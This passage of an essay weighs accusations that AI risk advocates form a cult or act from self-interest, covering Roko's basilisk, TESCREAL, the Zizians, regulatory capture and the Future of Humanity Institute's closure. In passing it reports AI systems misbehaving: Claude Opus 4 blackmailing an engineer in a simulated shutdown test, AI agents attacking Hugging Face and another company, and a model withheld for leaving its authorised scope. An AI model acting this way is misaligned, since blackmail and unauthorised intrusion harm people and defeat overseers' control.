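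4. Nobody should build a machine that reasons this way.

The machine in the second step was modelled on the goal that Yudkowsky had suggested for a safe AI.

Other users mostly rejected the argument. They pointed out that once the machine exists, torturing people for past decisions uses up resources and changes nothing. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's decision theory may not find this decisive, but the third step has other problems. The machine would do even better to have people believe the threat and then not carry it out. The person would also need to know in detail how the machine works, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on earth knew enough to be blackmailed this way, even on purpose.

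In 2010 he was less calm. He called Roko an idiot, partly in capital letters, then deleted the post and banned the subject. He said the post could give people nightmares, and Roko had reported that somebody at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) was already having them. He also said the post could give a distant superintelligence a motive to carry out its threat, if anyone thought about the threat in enough detail.

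A few months later an anonymous editor added the episode to RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, and inferred from the ban that LessWrong's users accepted the argument. Because those users could not discuss it on their own forum, RationalWiki remained the main source for several years. Its editors assumed that Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's programme. In 2014 *Slate* wrote that at least some LessWrong members believed all the argument's premises. According to the Alignment Forum, nobody who repeats this claim has offered evidence for it beyond the ban.

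Alignment Forum is not neutral, but a hostile source supports part of its account. *Roko's basilisk*, a 2021 copy of RationalWiki's article, suggests replacing "artificial intelligence" with "God" and the supposed bargain across time with "prayer". But it also reports that LessWrong users often posted silly extrapolations of the site's ideas, which others almost always voted down and ignored.

Yudkowsky later said that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He said he had never thought Roko's version was right, but had worried that some variant of it might be dangerous. This is plausible, though his 2010 comment did warn that thinking about such machines could give them a motive, so readers had reason to think he saw a real danger. The episode is poor evidence that LessWrong's members feared a machine-made hell. It is better evidence of how the site treated dissent, because its founder deleted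 a criticism of his own proposal and kept the subject closed for more than five years. Still, a ban on discussing one subject on one website is a mild punishment.

### Accounts from inside

*Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, interviewed people in the rationalist community for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an article on why several small groups around the community went wrong. Some of them thought that the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, supplied the raw material for a cult. The magazine did not accuse him of running one, and reported that he had kept his distance from the community's group houses and organisations, surrounded himself with people who disagreed with him, and discouraged social isolation.

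If this is accurate, Yudkowsky does not fit Singer's description of a leader. *Asterisk* attributed the problem partly to his readers, who often want a trustworthy authority. That would explain how a small group could form around somebody else, since nobody needs Yudkowsky's permission to claim such authority.

In October 2021 a former MIRI researcher responded on LessWrong to Zoe Curzi's account of her bad experiences at Leverage Research, a small organisation in the same circles. The researcher wrote that much of what Curzi described had also happened around MIRI, and other members of the community disputed this at length. Her post is good evidence that she suffered, but it doesn't show how many colleagues would agree with her. The post also shows that a former insider could accuse the community's best-known institute on the community's main forum.

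Effective altruists have made similar criticisms of their own movement. In 2022 a member argued in *Is EA a cult?* that it had some characteristics of a cult, though not in the extreme sense, pointing among other things to the money and effort it spends on winning converts, which members call community building. The writer thought someone who knew little about the movement would not be crazy to take it for a cult.

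One commenter in *EA may look like a cult* objected that a bad practice is bad for specific reasons and "not because it is also a thing cults do". This is right about recruitment, which political parties and universities also practise. The commenter did allow that the resemblance would itself be a warning if groups with some cult-like traits tend to acquire more. Yudkowsky had claimed in 2007 that they do, but the commenter doubted it, and neither had data.

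### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres have made the best-known attack on the ideas these communities share. They coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. It stands for seven movements or beliefs:

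- transhumanism
- extropianism, an early and libertarian branch of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the belief that a Singularity is coming and that people should work toward it
- cosmism, the hope of spreading intelligence through space
- rationalism, in LessWrong's sense
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that present decisions should give great weight to the far future

Torres had earlier written about existential risk from within the field.

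In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that the ideals behind the pursuit of AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They contend that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the movement's systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They also argue that its members use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. Gebru's research institute introduces the paper with a complaint about chief executives who promise utopia at a price that Sam Altman reportedly put at seven trillion dollars.

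In reply, Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* describes TESCREAL as a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the label is informative. One reason to doubt it is that the label covers people who want opposite things. Kurzweil looks forward to superhuman machines, while Yudkowsky wants nobody to build them. Gebru and Torres themselves urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of on AGI, so on that question they are closer to Yudkowsky than to the companies.

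The claim about ancestry has the same limits as the claim that the Singularity descends from Christian hopes, since a belief can come from eugenics without its present holders being eugenicists. The claim about present attitudes is more serious, and could be tested by looking at what people in these movements write and whom they hire. The point about accountability fits companies best, since they profit from AGI and can use promises of safety to argue against regulation. It is a poor fit for advocates who ask governments to stop the companies. None of these claims concerns obedience, isolation or punishment, so the paper can be right about power in the AI industry without showing that anybody belongs to a cult.

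### When the stakes seem to justify anything

Beliefs can still make extreme acts more likely, and Grba identifies the relevant ones as transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. Total utilitarianism aims at the greatest total welfare and so counts possible future people. If 10 quadrillion people could live in the future, an act that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save 10,000 expected lives. Somebody who took this calculation literally could justify killing a thousand people to achieve that reduction.

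Advocates can give the good practical answer that nobody can know a killing would lower the risk by so tiny an amount, and that it could easily raise the risk by discrediting safety work. But this answer depends on people admitting how little they know, which fanatics tend not to do. Grba grants that existential risk studies and effective altruism are not monolithic, and he cites critics within them.

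Yudkowsky's proposals come closest to the fourth criterion. In a March 2023 article in *Time*, he called for a worldwide halt to the largest training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. That June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in an essay that concern about AI risk had the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult, and he mentioned demands for air strikes and nuclear war. He based the comparison mainly on the belief in a coming catastrophe.

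Bombing a data centre in another country could start a war, so Andreessen was entitled to call the idea extreme. However, Yudkowsky proposed that states enforce an agreement, and he argued for this openly in a magazine. States have used force for similar reasons before, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. A reader can think the policy reckless without expecting Yudkowsky's followers to attack anyone.

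Fraud is the only extreme act for which a jury has convicted a prominent supporter. Sam Bankman-Fried, a large donor to effective altruism, was convicted in 2023 over the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, though people disagree about how far the movement explains what he did.

### The Zizians

The most serious case involves a small group that outsiders call the Zizians, after Jack LaSota, nicknamed Ziz. In January 2026 the Associated Press described the group as cultlike and linked it to six deaths (*Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense*). The AP also reported that radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI had drawn the members together, and that authorities considered LaSota the apparent leader.

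The six deaths linked to the group include those of two LaSota associates, so the figure is not a count of murders by the group. A California landlord fatally shot one associate in 2022, during what prosecutors describe as an attack on him. The other died in the January 2025 gunfight in Vermont that also killed a border agent. The other three were the landlord, who was stabbed to death that same month, and the parents of one member, who were shot at their home in Pennsylvania.

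Early in 2026, WHYY reported in *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* that seven members were in jail in three states awaiting trial. LaSota and two others faced trespassing, gun and drug charges in Maryland, where police had connected them to homicide investigations elsewhere. One member left jail on bail in February. The headline on the report by Scolforo and Whittle (2026), *'Zizian' cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity*, used "cult", but their opening sentence used the more careful "a group known to outsiders as Zizians".

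Prosecutors in Vermont accuse Teresa Youngblut of killing the border agent David Maland after a traffic stop, and she could face the death penalty if convicted. In July 2026 her lawyer wrote that there were reasons to question the "accuracy and forthrightness" of the police accounts (Keays, 2026, *'Substantial concerns'*). He also complained that the defence had received only limited evidence after 18 months, and feared that officers might delete material from their personal phones (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*). No court has ruled on these claims. On 28 September the judge held the first hearing in more than a year, said she would supervise the exchange of evidence, and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *'If you can't do it, I'll do it'*).

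The deaths, arrests and charges are documented, but Youngblut's guilt and motive have not been established. The Vermont shooting followed a traffic stop, so it is hard to see as an act on behalf of AI safety.

### Whether a fringe counts against a movement

If the charges are proved, the Zizians will meet the fourth criterion, and perhaps others. Whether that reflects on AI risk advocates generally depends on whether the movement's leaders encouraged the violence or protected the people who committed it. Relations between the two groups were hostile before anybody died. In November 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest against MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, an allied training organisation, outside a retreat in California.

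A looser kind of responsibility is harder to dismiss. People who tell young, anxious readers that the world may soon end should expect some of them to take it badly, and *Asterisk*'s interviewees thought the community's founding texts attracted people looking for an authority. Advocates can't easily say that such people have nothing to do with them, because Yudkowsky warned in his 2007 essay that groups who think cults are "led and populated by mutants" will not make the effort to avoid becoming one.

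Critics who treat the deaths as evidence against the AI risk argument would have to explain why the deaths are not also evidence against veganism. People don't judge whether animals suffer by the conduct of a few violent vegans. The deaths might show that these communities are unusually dangerous to belong to, but establishing that would require knowing how many people belong to them and how often similar young adults commit violent crimes. Nobody seems to have made that comparison.

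### The same test for enthusiasts

Way of the Future, Levandowski's church for the worship of AI, is the clearest case of religion among people who welcome superhuman machines, but it is a weak case of fanaticism. A group can be openly religious and meet none of the four criteria. Levandowski closed the church and gave its money away, which the authoritarian leader Singer describes would be unlikely to do, and only Levandowski's word supports the size of the following he later claimed.

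Accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, have no single leader to obey, but some of them describe the stakes in terms as absolute as Yudkowsky's. In his 2023 manifesto, Andreessen wrote that slowing AI causes preventable deaths, and that these deaths are a form of murder. RationalWiki's version of the basilisk relies on the same premise, that people die every day because a machine that could have saved them doesn't exist yet. If enormous stakes tempt people toward extreme acts, they should tempt both sides. Neither Andreessen nor Yudkowsky has told followers to attack anyone, though calling opponents murderers is likely to inflame tempers.

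In *Making God*, Emily Gorcenski applies the religious charge to the builders of AI. She compares their ambitions to manifest destiny, the nineteenth-century belief that God meant Americans to take the whole continent. Her best evidence is a 1989 statement by the mathematician and novelist Rudy Rucker, who thought that people were destined to hand over "the torch of life and intelligence" to computers. She argues that whenever AI failed to deliver, its champions responded with more faith. She overstates the failures in saying that the field had met none of its goals by the 1990s, since a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Her essay is also mostly about what enthusiasts believed, and people can hold on to a disappointed hope without coercing anyone. To show fanaticism among the builders, a critic would need evidence from inside the companies of what happens to employees who object.

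## The charge of careerism and self-interest

Critics also accuse AI risk advocates of acting out of self-interest. Some say researchers spread fear to win grants, jobs and book sales. Some say companies call their products dangerous to advertise how powerful they are, and others say companies want rules that will shut out their rivals. McCarthy's 1976 remark about a struggle over tenure at MIT was a small early example. The accusation gained much of its force later, when AI companies began to warn about their own products.

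### How self-interest weakens testimony

The same inference lies behind all these accusations:

1. X gains if people believe P.
2. People are more likely to assert something when they gain from others believing it, whether or not it is true.
3. X's word is therefore weaker evidence for P than the word of someone with nothing to gain.

The inference is sound, and some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a serious danger is real. An independent expert would warn 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not, so that expert's warning raises the listener's estimate to about 47 percent. Someone whose salary depends on the alarm might warn 95 percent of the time if the danger were real and 70 percent if it were not. That person's warning raises the estimate only to about 13 percent,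 so it is much weaker evidence for the danger, but it isn't evidence against it.

As with other motives, self-interest is a reason to discount a person's word but not their published argument. Published results need a little more care, because someone with an interest can choose which results to publish, but other people can repeat the work. For example, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) holds one test against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic itself reported that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 percent of runs of an extreme simulated shutdown. Anyone who suspects the company of choosing a dramatic scenario can write other scenarios and run them on its models.

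### Grants, posts and book sales

Marc Andreessen made the accusation against researchers in *Why AI Will Save the World*, the June 2023 essay in which he also called AI risk a cult. Writing on the website of his investment firm, a16z, he said there was now a whole profession of AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers who "are paid to be doomers," and that readers should treat their statements accordingly.

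Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy replied in a footnote that safety research could not be a significant "scheme" to collect money. They argued that there are few safety researchers, and that if they all lost their jobs because safety turned out to be easy, humanity would still be better off than if nobody had looked. This is probably true, but it doesn't address Andreessen's question of what the researchers themselves gain from the alarm.

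A better reply is that the warnings came before the money. Yampolskiy writes that AI safety began outside academia because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical. Before 2015, someone who wanted to work on it full time had few possible employers apart from MIRI, which was funded by donations, and a handful of university institutes. Wiener and Good had made their names in other fields before they gave their warnings. By 2015, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had spent more than a decade on the subject.

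The position is different for people entering the field now. By 2021 Yampolskiy could list research centres at MIT, Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge, as well as companies with safety teams. Anthropic has advertised salaries above $300,000 for alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Staff at such companies may also receive shares, and Wilcox values Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion at its 2026 stock market launch. A 0.001% holding would be worth about $15 million at that price.

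But a researcher's financial interest depends on how much more safety work pays than the other jobs they could get. The companies that hire safety researchers also hire people with similar skills to make models more capable, presumably for similar money. A researcher with that choice gains little by believing in the danger. Andreessen's suspicion is more reasonable about people who work for advocacy groups or write books about the danger, since they might struggle to earn as much without raising the alarm.

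Yudkowsky has a book to sell, and its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is alarming. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that people have long been reluctant to sound alarmist and that the title might put some readers off, but that somebody had to say what was happening. Critics who accuse people like him of selling fear have books to sell too, so a reader who discounts one side for this reason should also discount the other.

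### "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster"

In their book *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna accuse AI risk advocates of advertising. According to Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, they looked at who had signed public statements about AI risk and accepted that some signatories were genuinely concerned. For others, they wrote, the supposed danger was "a splashy way to hype their power" and attract money. They said Elon Musk and Sam Altman wanted investment in their own companies, and Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, wanted funding for his institute. They summed up their view as "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster," and told KQED that AI boosters and doomers are two sides of the same coin.

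The description fits Altman better than Bourgon. OpenAI needs investors, and an investor may well read "this could end the world" as "this will be enormously valuable". MIRI also needs money, but it wants nobody to build superintelligence, so it has no product to advertise. Bender and Hanna say that nearly all doomers think AI development does more good than harm. This fairly describes the company leaders who signed such statements, but not Yudkowsky, who had called for a worldwide halt to the largest training runs two years before they wrote this.

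The accusation also depends on what AI can do, because a company isn't running a con if its product is as powerful as it claims. In *"The AI Con" Con*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued that the picture of AI in the book *The AI Con* would have been accurate in 2020 but was out of date. In 2026, after the book came out, AI agents broke into a real company, which is evidence against the view that warnings about AI are pure hype.

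The science writer Adam Becker reviewed Yudkowsky's book in *The Atlantic* under the title "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", according to Karpf's *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*. Becker thinks that most technology experts who invoke apocalyptic scenarios are grifters. But he argues that even the sincere ones "serve the same interests" as those who expect AI to solve every problem, because both groups make the technology seem all-powerful. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* is milder. It argues that doomers may have reached their conclusions in good faith, but that companies with plenty to gain helped make them prominent, for instance when leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

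Becker's claim is about effects, so evidence of sincerity doesn't answer it. Religion News Service supports it with a Super Bowl commercial in which the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines Amazon's assistant Alexa+ killing him in several ways. Amazon evidently did not expect the idea of a murderous machine to put customers off, but the commercial makes fun of the fear, so Amazon may have wanted to defuse it. Anthropic's stock market value shows that years of warnings did not scare investors away, but not whether the warnings attracted them.

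Most people who have looked closely at the advocates consider them sincere. Schneier on Security (2023) says "these people are serious, and they mean the words they use", but complains that a powerful technology elite amplifies their message. The Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who considers both doomers and accelerationists sincere. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that policy makers often take talk of AGI for a marketing ploy, while the engineers pursue AGI as "an entirely serious goal". She had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, so she had no obvious reason to help with his marketing.

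The headline of Reason's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026), an interview with Jack Clark, quotes him calling AI "the most powerful technology ever built". He could use the same words to warn a senator or to impress a customer.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 for two groups that benefit from the same ban. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol because they thought drink was harmful, and bootleggers profited because the laws removed their legal competitors. Andreessen applied the phrase to AI in his 2023 essay. SiliconANGLE (2023) paraphrases his Baptists as the missionaries of the moral panic and his bootleggers as those who take advantage of it. These bootleggers include chief executives who want the government to protect them from new competitors, an outcome economists call regulatory capture.

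His main example was the reform of American banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were too big to fail, he wrote, but the big banks took over the process and are now much larger. He argued that bootleggers usually win even when the Baptists are right, so his comparison does not show that the danger is imaginary. He acknowledged that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and gave separate arguments against each fear. He also has his own interest in the matter, since AI is central to many of the start-ups he invests in, as Fortune (2023) pointed out.

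The concern about rules is reasonable because the cost of following them does not grow in proportion to a company's size. Suppose a new rule costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $40 billion, but twice the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million. A rule that applied only to large developers would cost the start-up nothing.

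David Sacks made the accusation of regulatory capture while serving as President Trump's adviser on AI. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account on a partisan website, follows his remarks over eighteen months. In May 2025 Sacks granted that mass unemployment and loss of control were legitimate worries, but said that people were hyping them "to a level that there's simply no evidence for" and that Anthropic had an agenda. In October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened American start-ups.

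Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a public statement that month. He wrote that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that a California law the company had supported exempted developers with annual revenue below $500 million. The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but not about larger rivals. Wilcox points out that Anthropic has lobbied for limits on selling advanced chips to China and has cast suspicion on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so restricting chip sales and open-weight models would hold back its competitors. The accusation is therefore partly true, because Anthropic would profit from some of the rules it recommends. That does not make the rules bad, since restricting a dangerous technology will usually help somebody.

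In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposal for a body that would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that the wait for approval would let China win. Unlike his remarks about agendas, this argument is about consequences, and supporters of the proposal could answer it by estimating how long the tests would take.

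Sacks went further in September, after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints his response. He told Amodei and Altman that their companies were the frontier and could slow down without permission, special treatment under antitrust law, or a new regulator. He said that doing so would earn them goodwill, and that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He also told them to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic", since a damaging cyberattack could expose them to enormous liability. On CBS News he said that someone who thinks AI will end humanity should explain how to make it safe or "step aside and let someone else lead it", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

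It is reasonable to ask people who say a product is dangerous to stop making it. Anthropic has long replied that powerful AI is coming whatever it does, so it is better for companies that care about safety to lead. This argument serves Anthropic's interests, which is a reason to examine it. Sacks weakened it by pointing out that the two leading companies could agree to slow down together. But he also said that China would race ahead if American companies paused all development, which is essentially Anthropic's own reason for not stopping alone.

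Sacks also said the evaluator METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If he is right, outsiders should give less weight to METR's judgments, including its account of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They need not doubt the attack itself, because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers, and OpenAI did not gain by taking the blame.

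People on the left share the worry about regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for thinking no regulation was necessary, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* says that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work", and that American and British policy has concentrated on large models and extreme, hypothetical risks. This would suit companies whose products are already causing harm, even if the rules did nothing to keep out competitors.

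### The interest in playing danger down

Yampolskiy makes the same accusation against AI developers, whose careers, shares and reputations depend on unobstructed development. He says any ethics panel would flag this as a conflict of interest. He compares developers to the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe and the oil companies that rejected concerns about the climate. He also recalls that after he and a colleague published a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted them, worried about its effect on AI funding.

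Yampolskiy admits his own interest as a safety researcher, but adds that as a human being he would also benefit from not being exterminated. Since both sides are biased, he suggests asking juries of scientists from other fields to weigh the evidence for particular claims. His comparison with tobacco is too strong, because tobacco and oil companies dismissed harms that researchers had measured, while nobody has measured the danger from superintelligence.

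Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, was more cautious in his 2018 paper *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a question better, from politicised scepticism, which has other aims, such as avoiding regulation. His model was the "tobacco strategy" of the 1950s, in which the industry told the public and officials that the science was unsettled so that the government would not regulate its product. Fossil fuel companies later did the same over acid rain and global warming. Baum did not take a side on whether superintelligence is dangerous.

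He found only hints of such a strategy in AI. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and most of the debate was civil. A survey he cited of 45 projects to build AGI found only two that dismissed the risks, though he noted that a company's publicity can contradict its scientists, as ExxonMobil's did on climate change. The clearest hints came from academics who wanted to protect their field. Early promises about AI had failed, and after a critical report in 1973 the British government's research council sharply cut its funding for AI. Researchers who remembered such cuts had a reason to play down both hopeful and frightening claims.

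According to the summary of his paper in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *October Newsletter*, Baum saw potential for much more politicised scepticism, especially if regulation became a serious prospect, but he did not claim it was inevitable. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Andreessen's firm and other technology investors were putting more than $100 million into political groups that opposed strict AI rules. That money may pay for the kind of scepticism Baum described, though a person can oppose strict rules without denying that AI is dangerous.

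| Who | Gains if people believe in the danger | Gains if people do not |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Grants, posts and readers | Little |
| AI companies | A reputation for powerful products, and perhaps rules that burden rivals | Fewer rules and calmer customers |
| Investors in AI start-ups | Little | Fewer rules for the companies they own |
| Academics in other areas of AI | Little | Protection from a backlash against their field |

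AI companies can profit from warning about AI's risks or from playing them down, so a critic can attribute anything they say to self-interest. The critic can dismiss warnings as advertising and compare reassurances to those of tobacco companies. Because the accusation fits any statement, it doesn't help a listener decide which ones to believe.

### People who acted against their interest

Actions that go against an advocate's own interests are more informative than words. In his essay, Andreessen used John von Neumann's remark that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin" to explain why people who build AI also warn about it. He advised readers to watch these people's actions instead of their words.

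Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks made current systems possible, had left Google a month earlier, at 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that the company had acted responsibly. He gave up little, since he was close to retirement and had sold his start-up to Google ten years before. But he had left the company that was paying him, and his warning reflected badly on his life's work.

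When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He told the *New York Times* that he had expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take such shares back. But resigning need not mean losing money. Jan Leike left OpenAI that spring, complained that safety had taken second place to products, and went to work for Anthropic.

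Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the AI race could threaten humanity by the end of the decade. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, with the company's stock market launch expected within weeks. Wilcox doubts that the warning was as spontaneous as it looked, because a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon. Sincere people use publicists too, and Wilcox does not show that anyone compensated Coxon for the shares. Coxon may still gain fame or a book contract, but to get either he would have given up valuable shares just before they went on sale.

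These cases restore some of the credibility that a paid advocate's testimony loses with listeners. They do not show that the danger is real, since sincere people can be mistaken, and they may be unrepresentative, because people who resign get more news coverage than people who stay for the money.

Some companies also held back models in 2026. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Sacks had written two weeks earlier that customers punish unpredictable models and that reliability was good business, which could explain the decision. He was at least partly right. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that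 the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. A company can therefore delay a product without sharing the advocates' fears. The delays count mainly against the accusation that warnings about AI risk are advertising, because a company that only wanted to look powerful could have issued the warning and sold the model anyway.

Anthropic's record of keeping its own promises is less flattering. In February 2026 Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic knew it had rivals when it made the pledge, which weakens any argument that a pause by one company achieves nothing if the others carry on.

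## What the labels did to academic and professional standing

For decades after Wiener's article, hardly any university or company paid anyone to study the danger, though AI companies now employ safety teams and warn the public about their own products. Advocates often blame ridicule for the early lack of paid research. The arguments may also have been too weak to persuade people, or researchers may have had no results to publish.

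If ridicule was the main reason safety work had low standing, researchers should recall avoiding the subject to protect their reputations, and they should have expressed more concern in surveys than in public. The same work should also have been better received under a plainer name. If the work had low standing because it was weak, its standing should have risen once there were results, even while critics kept calling the advocates a cult.

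### What researchers recall

Yampolskiy claims that AI safety began outside academia because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical. His only reference is a document that Yudkowsky published in 2001. Yudkowsky was self-taught and had no academic post to lose. His institute also began by trying to speed up the creation of superhuman AI, so scepticism about its dangers cannot be why he started outside a university. People with established reputations found a platform more easily, since Wiener published in *Science* and Vinge spoke at a symposium that NASA sponsored. Few colleagues took up their warnings, but computers were also too weak then to test such ideas.

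Yampolskiy also lists objections he planned to analyse later, including the fear that important AI researchers would get angry and retaliate. Testimony of this sort would support the ridicule explanation, but he does not report who expressed this fear or how many people shared it.

Better evidence comes from Bart Selman, a mainstream computer scientist. His account of the 2009 AAAI panel suggests that leading researchers judged the warnings partly by who made them and how they sounded.

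Advocates remember open contempt for their work. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg's (2024) history of the Oxford institute that Bostrom founded, says that many of its topics "once elicited sneers of derision". Müller and Bostrom (2016) noted in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that some people ignored the risks of superintelligent AI or considered them science fiction. In a 2018 poem about the institute, Bostrom joked that its staff's unusual habits were "shielded from ridicule" at Oxford, where people still wore mortar boards.

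None of these people names a researcher who gave up work on AI risk because of the labels. The closest case is Michael Anderson's account of how he and his wife kept to practical problems because others thought machine ethics was science fiction, but machine ethics was a different field. People who stayed away from AI risk might never have written about it, so the lack of names is not strong evidence that nobody stayed away.

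### The early institutions

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened in 2005 within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, with three years of funding. Sandberg, who joined in 2006, observes that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home, and that FHI began with none of these. Any new subject that falls between departments has this problem, even without hostile critics.

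In its early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as proper work, and appointment panels included outside faculty members who had to understand what a candidate did. The staff published 40 journal papers and 43 articles and book chapters between November 2005 and July 2007, but a major focus in those years was the ethics of human enhancement, the use of technology to improve human abilities. AI was one of the risks that worried them most, yet it became a core part of their research only after about 2010.

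Sandberg recalls that when FHI's researchers turned to AI, practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety. This objection was more specific than ridicule, and it was fair. The way to answer it was to produce results. FHI's researchers responded by regularly attending and publishing at AI conferences, partly out of genuine interest, and Sandberg thinks this helped make technical AI safety a credible field.

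Before Bostrom's book made the subject famous, it also had more support from prominent people and institutions than talk of exclusion suggests. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then new, spoke at FHI's 2011 conference on AI. FHI hired two technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and Cambridge gained a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Stuart Russell gave the keynote address at a conference FHI hosted in 2013.

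### Safety without superintelligence

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) offers a test of whether plainer wording helped. In it, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote about "accidents" in machine learning, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended. They argued that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines.

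"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used a cleaning robot as its main example. The robot may knock over a vase in its way if its designers reward it only for cleaning quickly, or switch off its camera if they reward it for seeing no mess. The vase example raises the question that Weld and Etzioni had asked about a robot's steamroller in 1994. The camera example resembles Wiener's war game, because the robot earns a high score without doing what its owner wants.

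"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" became a standard reference, as one would expect if science-fiction associations had held the subject back. But its authors also worked at respected laboratories and described problems on which a student could run experiments. Because the paper had better wording, credentials and problems than earlier work, its reception cannot show how much the wording mattered.

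Publication counts are also weak evidence of the field's standing. A 2020 literature analysis by Juric, Sandic and Brcic found a significant increase in AI safety research after 2015. But AI research as a whole was also growing fast, so the number of safety papers could have risen even if safety work had become no more respectable.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. The Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. The closure doesn't clearly show that academia had rejected the subject as disreputable. The institute had lasted 19 years and grown to about 40 staff, and in 2021 the British prime minister, speaking at the United Nations, quoted a book by Toby Ord, one of its researchers.

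In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that, according to Bostrom, the university's stated reason was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. Oxford gave no specific reason in its public statement. It said that it regularly considers how best to organise its research, and it recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field".

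Every former FHI member Ough spoke to believed that the faculty's freezes were meant to stifle their work. Staff invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into their account after the funder and the university had both approved it. One team that had been forecasting the spread of COVID-19 was offered money to expand, but the university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept.

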